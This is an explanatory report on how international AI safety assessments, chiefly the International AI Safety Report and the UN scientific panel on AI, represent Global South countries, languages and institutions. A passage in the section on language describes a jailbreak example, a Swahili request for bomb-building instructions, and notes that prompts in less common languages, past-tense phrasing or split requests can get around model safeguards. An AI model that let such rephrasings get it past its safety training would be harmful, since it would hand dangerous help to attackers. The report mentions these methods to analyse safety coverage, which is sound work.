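# How international AI safety assessments include the Global South

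## What these assessments are, and four questions to ask of them

An international AI safety assessment is a report or test that several countries make or commission together, in which experts set out what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how certain the findings are. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. In other assessments, government institutes give the same model the same requests in several languages and compare the answers. Governments don't have to act on any of these assessments, just as they don't have to act on the climate reports that scientists write for the UN.

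Governments want these assessments partly because no country can study the problem well alone. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the British deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that nations should meet to "understand [AI], govern it, harness its potential and contain its risks" (UN News, *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, 2023). When they met that November, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said countries had agreed for the first time to look together at the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time (Village Voice News, 2023). Governments also want independent advice. When the UN created its own scientific panel on AI, UN Geneva (2025) said the panel would give policymakers impartial, evidence-based guidance on risks, opportunities and impacts.

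Poor states have a more basic need. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that many countries cannot test models that companies build elsewhere or prepare properly for incidents such as cyberattacks. A ministry in Malawi that cannot test a model has to rely on someone else's test, so it matters a great deal whether the tester had Malawi in mind.

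### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The assessments developed around a series of summits and UN decisions. Most timelines start with the Bletchley summit. In *A new writing series*, a commentary for the US think tank the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) called the summit a watershed in bringing AI safety to the international stage.

- November 2023: the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
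- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second summit, in Seoul, where governments form a network of national AI safety institutes ("the Network").
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel on AI.
- November 2024: the Network meets in San Francisco.
- January 2025: the first edition of the International AI Safety Report ("the Report") appears, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.
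- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN panel").
- February 2026: the second edition of the Report appears.
- February 2026: the General Assembly appoints the UN panel's 40 members.
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit, in New Delhi.
- July 2026: the UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
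- November 2026: Barbados and the UN host a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

The United Nations calls its panel the first global scientific body on AI. The panel's yearly report goes to the Global Dialogue, so the UN now has its own channel alongside the one that began at Bletchley. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The meetings' hosts have also changed, from rich countries in Europe and East Asia to India and a Caribbean island. But we can learn little about what the assessments contain from where the meetings are held, and whether the meetings have moved "to the Global South" depends on how one defines the phrase.

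### Which countries count

There is no official list of the Global South. Akasaka (2023), a former UN Under-Secretary-General, found in *Don't let the term 'Global South' deceive you* that the term is not clearly defined and means more or less the same as "developing countries" or "the third world". OA Books Toolkit's *Global South* (2020) defines it by region, as Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania, which are mostly but not all low-income. Other researchers prefer "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, define that term by history as well as region, using it for countries in much the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as ethnic minorities.

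Here, the Global South loosely means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Counting them requires a more precise list. One candidate is the membership of the Group of 77, a coalition founded in 1964 that now has 134 members and is the largest intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in the UN. Membership is a political choice. States join to negotiate together, and they can stay after they grow rich.

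"Low- and middle-income countries" is a stricter term. Each July the World Bank groups economies by gross national income per person. *World Bank income groups* (Our World in Data, 2026) gives the current upper limits as $1,175 for low income, $4,635 for lower-middle and $14,375 for upper-middle. Economies above that are high-income. The two lists overlap heavily but differ on some of the countries that matter most in AI diplomacy.

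| Country | In the Group of 77? | World Bank income group |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Yes | High |
| Singapore | Yes | High |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | High |
| Barbados | Yes | High |
| Kenya | Yes | Lower-middle |
| Mexico | No | Upper-middle |
| Türkiye | No | Upper-middle |

These income groups come from the World Bank's list for the year to June 2026. None of the seven countries in the table changed group in the next update, which moved six countries up and none down, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?*. Türkiye may soon move up, as its vice president has said it will enter the high-income group, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enters high-income league for first time*.

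Treating Mexico as outside the Group of 77 seems the safer reading, though it is arguable. Mexico helped found the Group and left after joining the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, in 1994. The Yucatan Times' *Mexico rejoins G77+China multilateral forum* (2023) reported that the Group approved Mexico's return by acclamation in September 2023. Days later, however, China Daily's *Mexico spells out plan to take active role in G77+China* (2023) reported that the Mexican foreign ministry was still describing a request to take part that it had yet to present. The Group's website does not list Mexico, and the Group gives the same total of 134 members today as the press gave then.

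The definition of the Global South affects how many of the Network's members count as part of it. Before the Network's San Francisco meeting, GZERO Media listed ten members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Only Kenya is a low- or middle-income country, but Singapore also belongs to the Group of 77, so using that group as the definition doubles the Global South's share from one member to two.

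China distorts counts even more. The Group of 77 lists it as a member, China does not regard itself as one, and the World Bank puts it in the upper-middle-income group. Okolo and Raji report that China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent. The Global South therefore holds most AI patents if China is included, but only a small share otherwise.

Countries also move between income groups for reasons that have little to do with how people live. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which raised income per head on paper. Jordan moved up a group after statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. A figure for "low-income countries" may therefore cover different countries from one year's assessment to the next, so each count below includes the definition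 used.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Knowing which countries to look at does not tell us how to compare the harm they face. Disaster and climate scientists have a useful way of doing it. They split risk into parts and, in the simplest version, multiply them:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a cyclone. Exposure is how many people and how much property lie in its path. Vulnerability is how badly the cyclone hurts them, which depends on the strength of the houses, whether anyone issued a warning and whether the hospital has a generator. Multiplying the three is a simplification, since they affect one another, but it correctly gives a risk of zero when any of them is zero. For example, a large cyclone over empty ocean poses no risk because no people or property are exposed to it.

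The same split works for AI. Suppose criminals use AI models to run 10 hacking campaigns a year against banks and hospitals (all numbers here are invented). Those 10 campaigns are the hazard, which is the same for every country. Country A uses AI and online services heavily, so half of the campaigns reach it (exposure 0.5), but its banks have good defences and only one in ten of those campaigns does serious damage (vulnerability 0.1). Country B uses these technologies much less, so only one campaign in ten reaches it (exposure 0.1), but six in ten of those do serious damage (vulnerability 0.6).

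- Country A: 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 serious incidents a year
- Country B: 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 serious incidents a year

So country B, which uses AI less, is hurt more. An assessor who considered only the hazard would wrongly rate the two countries as equal, and one who also considered exposure would wrongly rate A as five times worse off than B.

If country B caught up with A in its use of AI while its defences stayed the same, its expected harm would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 serious incidents a year, six times the figure for A. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI to spread quickly in poor countries and plans to deal with safety afterwards. But the ranking of the two countries is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. At B's original level of AI use, lowering its vulnerability from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce its expected harm to 0.4, and A would again be worse off. People have to measure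 which country is at greater risk, because the formula alone cannot settle it.

Some real figures show roughly the same pattern as the invented ones. On exposure, Okolo and Raji cite data from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide. On vulnerability, Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams (specialists who respond to cyberattacks) in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The World Bank's list to June 2026 has 87 high-income and 25 low-income economies, which means nearly six teams per high-income economy and about one for every four low-income economies. The count is a crude measure because it leaves out how good the teams are, and rich countries have more systems to defend, but these limits are unlikely to fully explain such a large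 gap.

Low internet use also protects a country less than it might seem. Foreign criminals can use AI to attack a country's central bank even if the country itself uses hardly any AI.

### The four questions

An assessment can fail the Global South when someone picks the experts, when the experts decide which harms to study, when they write advice that assumes a working regulator, or when they choose the language of a test. We therefore ask the same four questions of every case in the sections that follow.

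1. Who takes part, and with what power?
2. Do the assessors estimate harm country by country, or only for the world as a whole?
3. Do they assess institutional readiness, meaning a state's ability to test, regulate and respond to AI?
4. Are language and region structural or incidental to the result?

Participation is the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to misread. Okolo criticised the early summits for how they selected participants and for the limited socioeconomic diversity of the countries present. The UN's meetings have been broader. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, noted that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 Global Dialogue had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But attending a meeting gives a participant little power. An expert who comments on a draft has more,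 an author who writes a chapter has more still, and whoever decides what the chapters will cover probably has the most. A list of nationalities doesn't show these differences, so the question covers power as well as presence.

The formula is useful for assessing harm by country. Many assessors describe hazards carefully but do not go on to assess exposure and vulnerability. Countries can differ in vulnerability even when a hazard threatens all of them. A pandemic, for example, does more damage in a country with few hospital beds than in one with many. Some would argue that a breakdown by country adds little when the worry is an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, because everyone is exposed. This argument has some merit for exposure but much less for vulnerability.

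The choice of hazards also depends on who draws up the list. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy included hazards such as electronic waste, the strain that data centres may put on water supplies, and the erosion of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity. A team that started from frontier models might never consider these.

Institutional readiness covers a state's laws, agencies, skilled staff, data and money. It overlaps with vulnerability, because a state that responds quickly limits the damage, but it is a separate question because it also determines whether the state can use the assessment. For example, a government that employs no evaluators cannot follow sound advice to evaluate a model before deployment. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit called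 for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South.

Language and region are harder to judge because nearly everyone now mentions them. Okolo pointed out that standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models) rely heavily on English and American knowledge. Readers need a way to tell whether a team has dealt with that problem or only acknowledged it.

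This report uses a deletion test to distinguish structural factors from incidental ones. A factor is structural if it changes an assessment's scope, method or findings, and incidental if an editor could delete every mention of it without changing any of these. The test is this report's own working definition and does not come from the literature.

Suppose an assessment says, "The model refused 95 percent of harmful requests, though its behaviour may differ in other languages." Language is incidental here, because deleting everything after the comma changes neither the method nor the result. If the testers had also put the requests in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, and the refusal rate had fallen to 70 percent, language would be structural, because deleting it would remove part of the method and one of the main findings.

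An incidental caveat may be true, and testers ought to print it, but it doesn't help an official in Abuja work out what the model will do in Hausa. Length is a poor guide to whether material is incidental or structural. An editor could cut a whole chapter on the importance of inclusion without changing any result, while one extra column in a table of scores might be the most important thing in the document. Some cases will be close. If experts lower their stated confidence in a finding because all the evidence comes from rich countries, that counts as structural, because region has changed the finding, if only a little.

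## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a common evidence base on AI. The UK Government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by two full editions. In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them, using evidence published before December 2025, but do not recommend policies.

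### Who writes it and who comments

A team of writers drafts the chapters, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. They also send it to senior advisers, most of them prominent researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider all the comments and use the ones they think appropriate. The secretariat consists of staff from the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio works.

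The writers hold most of the power. They have "full discretion" over the content, Bengio is ultimately responsible for it, and the panel gives "technical feedback only". A country's influence therefore depends a good deal on whether its experts write the report or comment on it. The table counts both groups by the two definitions of the Global South introduced earlier, with China included and with the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026.

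| Group | Total | Group of 77 | Low- or middle-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, by institution | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| Senior advisers, by institution | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert Advisory Panel, by country | 29 | 12 | 11 |

The 33 writers are two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Two of them work independently. Of the other 31, 30 belong to institutions in Europe or North America, such as Oxford, Stanford and the French institute Inria, and one, Kwan Yee Ng, belongs to Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. No writer works for an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Affiliation shows which regions' universities and think tanks the writers come from, but it is only a rough guide to which regions they know well, since someone at Stanford may have grown up in Lagos.

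The senior advisers are slightly more geographically diverse. Two are at Tsinghua University in China, one at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and one at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. None works for an African or Indian institution.

The panel is much broader. It includes 12 Group of 77 members, or 11 without China: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Defining the Global South by income gives 11 countries, including China. This definition excludes Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates because they are rich, and adds Mexico, Türkiye and Ukraine. Only eight of the panel's 29 countries belong to the Global South on both definitions.

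The poorest countries have very little representation even on this panel. It includes 18 high-income countries, six upper-middle-income, four lower-middle-income (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines) and one low-income, Rwanda. About one in five of the world's high-income economies is on the panel, compared with one in 25 of the low-income ones. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries among the 29.

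According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice last updated in July 2025, the seats belong to the 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley in 2023, plus the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Which governments may comment therefore still depends on the 2023 invitations, which did not include South Africa, Egypt or Bangladesh, however much AI may matter to them now. The notice also names a nominee from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is missing from the published edition's list. The web summary *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the total at 29 nations.

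According to the July 2025 notice, Kenya nominated an official from its ICT ministry, Nigeria an adviser to its digital economy minister, and Rwanda the head of its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Brazil and India nominated professors. The UN's nominee was its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The Philippines and Australia had not yet nominated anyone, although the planning phase for the new edition was nearly over.

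There is a decent case for keeping the panel weak. If nominees could veto text, governments could remove findings they disliked, and several governments on the panel have AI companies to protect. But a weak panel disadvantages some countries more than others. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda can only comment on the text, whereas Britain and Canada can comment and also have researchers at their institutions writing it. Researchers at American institutions write it too, although the US government is not on the published list of those commenting.

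Reviewers have no more power than the panel, but they include more of the Global South. At least five of the nearly 50 organisations that reviewed the draft are African: the African Centre for Technology Studies and the company Qhala, both in Kenya; the Certa Foundation's Center for Law and Innovation and the company Digital Umuganda, both in Rwanda; and the Equiano Institute, which works on AI safety in Africa. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and NASSCOM, the technology industry's association, are from India. Reviewers from elsewhere in Asia include AI Safety Asia, the South Korean firms LG AI Research and Naver, the Emirati firm G42 and the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Policies Association. For comparison, Australia alone supplied at least four, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

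### A narrower second edition

Bengio writes in the foreword that the team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". The new edition covers "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It addresses eight subjects: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of human control, labour markets and human autonomy. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

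The distinction between frontier risks and other risks is less clear than it sounds, and it seems to depend more on what the team judged worth its time than on the risks themselves. The International AI Safety Report includes fake sexual images, although people can make them with cheap tools and no technical skill, and excludes bias, which can affect the newest models as well as old ones. According to the report, some "emerging risks" are already causing documented harm, so the term does not refer only to future risks.

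The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no sections on electronic waste, data centres' water use or the loss of indigenous knowledge, all of which are concerns in the African Union's strategy. It discusses data centres' electricity use in some detail, but mainly as something that might slow AI progress. A community that competes with a data centre for power or water would need to consult other sources.

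The 2025 edition also had a section on the global divide in AI research and development. That section is gone, though the footnote's examples of what has changed do not include it. The part on systemic risks (risks from the wide use of AI across society) now covers only labour markets and human autonomy.

Parts of the old subject still appear elsewhere in the report. One chart shows that developers in the United States produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024, those in China 24.2 percent, and everyone else 12.3 percent. (The shares add up to 101 percent, so at least one must be slightly off.) The report uses the chart to argue that if hospitals and banks everywhere run on a few models, one fault can spread to all of them. It also notes that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that the largest training runs may cost over $1 billion by 2027, but the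 concern there is that independent researchers cannot check companies' work.

Both points matter to poor countries, but neither quite addresses the question of the divide, which is whether countries that build no leading models can influence how the models work or earn much from them. Readers can infer part of the answer from the chart and the cost figures, but the International AI Safety Report no longer assesses the divide as a risk in its own right.

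### Language, region and income in the text

The International AI Safety Report warns in its introduction that differences in AI use, infrastructure and institutions mean that "risks may manifest differently across countries and regions". This is surely true, but no finding in the following chapters depends on the sentence, so it is incidental by the deletion test. The later chapters may address these differences in more depth, which a section-by-section check would show.

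| Section | Matter on language, region or income | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Risks may differ between countries | Incidental |
| 1.2 Current capabilities | Models do worse in some languages, cultures and countries | Structural |
| 2.2.1 Reliability | None | Nothing to delete |
| 2.3.1 Labour markets | Jobs at stake, adoption and growth by level of income | Structural |
| 3.1 Challenges | Safeguards fail in some languages; states differ in capacity | Incidental |
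| 3.4 Open-weight models | Open models help poorer communities take part | Close, probably structural |
| 3.5 Resilience | The right measures depend on context; a survey by region | Mostly incidental |

The International AI Safety Report has its best material on language in Section 1.2, which cites an evaluation of models in 83 languages. The models performed much worse in languages that have few digital resources or use non-Latin scripts. In another study, models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. Other researchers found that models reason better in languages with plenty of data and recall facts less well about lower-income countries. Developers have less reason to notice these gaps because the benchmarks they use are mostly in English.

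The International AI Safety Report treats weaker performance in languages with little digital presence as a main finding. Its summary of what AI can do lists this among five limitations that most experts agree AI cannot yet overcome, along with difficulty with multi-day projects and household robotics.

The finding is largely absent from the chapter on risks. The obvious place for it is Section 2.2.1, on reliability, which covers false information, bad computer code and misleading medical advice. There, the International AI Safety Report cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. It gives no breakdown by language or country, so readers cannot tell whether a nurse in Addis Ababa who asks in Amharic would get harmful answers more often than that. The Ethiopian culture result gives some reason to suspect so, although knowing about local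 food and customs is not the same as knowing about medicine.

The International AI Safety Report returns to language in its chapter on risk management. It notes in section 3.1 that a prompt in a language uncommon in a model's training data can sometimes get around the model's safety measures. According to section 3.3, on technical safeguards, some researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in such languages, many of which are spoken mainly in the Global South. A table in that section illustrates a "jailbreak" (a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training) with a request in Swahili for instructions to build a bomb.

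These passages are incidental by the deletion test, because removing the Swahili example would not change the conclusion it supports. The International AI Safety Report concludes that safeguards do not work in every setting, and it has plenty of other evidence, such as attacks that put a request in the past tense or split it into harmless-looking steps.

The result reflects how the International AI Safety Report uses the evidence, though it seems a little harsh given the subject's importance. The report treats Swahili as a tool for attackers, but tens of millions of people speak it every day, and a safeguard that works poorly in Swahili gives them a worse product. Someone in Dar es Salaam who asks about medicines might get an answer that safety training would have stopped in English. The report adds that many leading models now resist most of the tricks in its table. That is reassuring about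 the attack, but it is weaker evidence of how well safety training serves ordinary Swahili speakers.

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes countries by income most in section 2.3.1, on labour markets. It cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones, whether by replacing workers or helping them. It gives no figure for low-income countries. It also cites a study that puts AI's possible boost to growth in advanced economies at more than twice that in low-income countries. The report warns that companies may have less reason to send service work abroad once machines can do it cheaply at home, which would close off a path that poorer countries have used to develop. The Philippines, with its large call-centre industry, is an obvious example.

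This material is structural, because deleting it would remove the section's estimates by income level and its whole discussion of inequality between countries. The evidence about what has happened to workers is much narrower, since the national studies come from Denmark, the United States and the United Kingdom. The International AI Safety Report states that data on AI use by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States. The estimates for poorer countries are therefore projections based on little observed data.

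Section 3.4 covers open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Users can run these models on their own machines and adapt them, for instance to a minority language that a large company has ignored. The International AI Safety Report argues that without such access, people in low-resource regions may miss out on AI's benefits and on taking part in its development. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the model.

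The International AI Safety Report's assessment of open models depends partly on its inclusion of poorer regions. Without them, the report would still find both benefits and risks, because open models also help researchers and protect private data. But access for people who could never afford to train a model is one of the most important benefits it names, and leaving it out would shift the balance towards restriction. The report says who gains from open models but not which countries would suffer most if criminals misused them.

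Section 3.5 covers societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to resist shocks from AI, absorb them, recover and adapt. This is largely the same subject as vulnerability, but the section does not compare countries in detail. The report says that suitable measures depend on geography, language and social conditions, and it lists relevant factors such as digital infrastructure and institutional capacity, but it does not explain how the measures would change. Its main table gives examples rather than recommendations, including vaccine stockpiles, offline backups and insurance, and does not indicate which countries could afford them.

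The exception is a chart from the World Economic Forum, which asked 409 people in 57 countries how well prepared they thought their country was for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The chart provides a real regional comparison that would be lost without it, so that part is structural. However, the sample is small, averaging about seven people per country, and the survey measures confidence, which may be high even where defences are poor.

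### The gap in AI adoption

The most prominent regional finding in the 2026 edition, listed among its key developments, is the gap in AI adoption. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of people in some countries use AI, while the rate is probably below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest rates, and most other countries with high adoption are in Europe and North America.

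The numbers come from Microsoft. The summary refers to the population, but the underlying map covers people of working age. This difference matters more in countries with many children. In a hypothetical country where working-age people make up 55 percent of the population, 8 percent of them use AI, and nobody else does, the rate for the whole population would be 0.08 × 0.55, or 4.4 percent. In reality, some children and pensioners use chatbots, so the true figure would be higher, but comparing the two kinds of rate would still be misleading.

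Microsoft's method is also weakest where adoption is lowest. The company started mostly from anonymised data on Windows users, then adjusted for how many people own a computer and how many use AI on their phones. In a country where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends heavily on that adjustment. The figure of "under 10 percent" could be off by quite a lot, but it would take an error of more than 40 percentage points to close the gap with Singapore.

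The same edition reports that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week in 2025, but it does not break that figure down by country. It also cites surveys in which the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by the middle of 2025. The 46 percent is not directly comparable with the 10 percent for poorer regions, because the first figure comes from asking workers and the second largely from devices. The speed of the American increase suggests that any estimate from 2025 is now dated, and the figures for Africa, Asia and Latin America may have risen too.

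Low adoption of AI reduces exposure to some risks. People who do not use AI companions, the chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, cannot become dependent on them. Low adoption gives far less protection against fraud with cloned voices, because a criminal can use AI to target anyone with a phone. It is also a disadvantage if AI makes workers more productive, because the countries that use it least will gain least. The International AI Safety Report makes this last point in its discussion of inequality but does not discuss how adoption affects each of the other risks.

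### What the Indian minister asked for

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote one of the forewords to the second edition, which came out shortly before India hosted the New Delhi summit. Vaishnaw argues that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". He also calls for responsible openness of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation.

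The International AI Safety Report covers some of these issues. It has a full section on openness and a short but balanced passage on cooperation in section 3.1. According to that passage, states that don't cooperate struggle to deal with harms that start abroad, and companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, but cooperation requires states to give up some sovereignty and some freedom to experiment. Access to computing power comes up several times, mostly as a problem for university researchers and small organisations. Inclusion comes up in separate passages on language, jobs and open models.

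The report's treatment of institutional readiness is its weakest. The phrase does not appear in the three main chapters. The closest reference is to "uneven governance capacity across countries" in a list of cross-border problems, which doesn't specify which states lack capacity or what they lack. Section 3.1 explains well why governments in general struggle, because models improve from month to month, laws take years, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. These difficulties apply in both Brussels and Lilongwe. But Brussels has an AI Office to which companies have promised to report serious incidents, and a government without such an office has a different problem from one whose office is slow.

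The lack of attention to readiness also makes the rest of the report less useful. For example, the section on labour markets suggests that policymakers track AI adoption, employment and wages across occupations and adjust their policies as they go, although it explains a few paragraphs earlier that such data barely exist outside the United States. A labour ministry with no regular survey cannot follow this suggestion and would first need to know what a basic survey requires.

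The International AI Safety Report is not bound by its foreword, and its writers chose its scope independently of any minister. This edition also refers to governance guides from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so its examples are not all from rich countries. But describing a guide that governments have published is not the same as assessing whether they have the staff and money to apply it.

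### Does the narrow scope justify the gaps?

Bengio and colleagues give a serious reason for keeping the report to frontier AI. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lead to bad policies while waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The dilemma is worst where the scientific evidence is weakest. Privacy and copyright already have specialised lawyers, regulators and long case histories, but regulators have no established figure for the chance that a chatbot will help a novice make a biological weapon. A team of 33 writers can review eight difficult subjects carefully or a much longer list badly. The careful review seems more useful, perhaps most of all to poor states, which are least able to do it themselves.

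The narrow scope also avoids duplicating the work of the UN panel, which has a broader remit. The International AI Safety Report states that it aims to complement the panel's work. A limited number of experts can assess these risks, and asking two groups of them to write the same chapter on bias would waste their time.

Finally, harms from frontier AI can cross borders. An engineered virus would spread whether or not a country had an AI industry. A flaw in widely used software affects users in both Nairobi and New York, and a few AI models underpin products all over the world. If harms spread this way, people in Malawi benefit from an accurate account of the danger no matter where its authors work. Someone who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is likely might add that compiling regional tables takes time away from preventing it.

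Together, these are good reasons to leave out copyright but much weaker reasons to leave out who is harmed, because the frontier risks that the report still covers also depend on exposure and vulnerability.

The International AI Safety Report says it is uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more, and largely discusses this as a single global balance. But AI could easily favour attackers in some places and defenders in others. A large bank can buy AI tools that find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, while a small hospital system with no security team faces the same improved attackers without the improved defence. The shortage of incident response teams in low-income countries suggests that this is a practical concern.

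Some of the measures against biological risk in the resilience section reduce the hazard itself. Companies that screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, for example, protect everyone, including people in countries without such screening. Other measures protect only those who have them. A vaccine stockpile in Switzerland does little for Rwanda unless its owner agrees to share it. The International AI Safety Report lists both kinds of measure in the same table without separating them, although a poor country would want to know the difference when deciding what to pay for and what to press others to do.

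The objection has less force for loss of control. If an AI system caused human extinction, which some of the experts cited consider plausible, the harm would not differ between countries. In milder cases it could. The International AI Safety Report says that the danger depends heavily on where people deploy AI and what they let it do, such as run a power grid or move money. Countries will differ in this, and it isn't obvious that poor ones will always be worse off. A state that has connected very little of its infrastructure to AI may be safer for a while.

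The best answer to this objection, and a partly right one, is that the Report's job is to summarise published research, and it cannot summarise regional studies that do not exist. In section 3.2, the Report calls for more research on how risks vary between regions, naming Asia, Africa and Latin America. But the lack of studies does not explain why the section on reliability leaves out the language findings in section 1.2, which were already in the same document. The section on labour markets also had patchy data, yet it compares richer and poorer economies within the Report's narrow scope.

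The International AI Safety Report could cover distribution across countries without returning to the broader scope of its earlier edition. It could identify which protective measures work across borders and which work only within them. For each risk, it could also state which countries the evidence comes from, and assign lower confidence where all of it comes from two or three rich countries. These additions would take perhaps a few pages and would still leave bias and copyright to others.

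The division of labour with the UN panel makes this more pressing. If the panel covers fairness, rights and the environment while the Report covers only frontier hazards, neither would clearly cover the question of whether an AI-assisted cyberattack would do more damage in Malawi than in Britain. The Report would leave it out because it concerns inequality, and the panel might leave it out because it concerns a frontier hazard.

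## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN panel could cover much of what the International AI Safety Report leaves out. It may assess AI's benefits and everyday effects as well as the dangers of frontier AI, and almost half of its members come from developing countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment, the Preliminary Report, on 1 July, four months after its first meeting.

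### What the panel may and may not do

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that António Guterres launched in 2023, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. UN member states promised to create a panel in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

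Under the resolution, the 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue, and they may publish shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

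The panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research, so if nobody has studied how AI affects farmers in Malawi, it can point out the gap but cannot do the research itself. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and it may not assess military AI. The resolution does not give it the power to test models or demand data from companies.

The panel has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to find staff "within existing resources", and donors have to cover the rest. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate earlier, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that starts in September 2027.

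### From 2,600 candidates to 40 members

Guterres had to start with an open call, and more than 2,600 people became candidates. Governments could also nominate people. Each candidate had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality. According to an Associated Press story in the Inquirer, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office.

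Guterres picked 40 of these candidates, or about one in 65. The resolution required him to weigh expertise, geography and gender, to consider countries at different levels of technological development, and to choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reported that he announced the list on 4 February 2026. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole eight days later.

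The vote on the panel's members was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Over 70 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The August resolution was adopted without a vote, but the United States demanded one on the panel's members. According to the UN's record of the meeting, the US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also complained that the selection was not transparent. This complaint has some merit, since the resolution lists the selection criteria but does not explain how reviewers should weigh them.

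Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained, neither with a recorded reason. Ukraine abstained because it considered the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank a possible conflict of interest. The member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to that group, so the group's support was broad but not unanimous.

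### Who the members are

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality and job. The table groups the nationalities by UN region and applies the two definitions of the Global South used earlier, with China included and with the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026.

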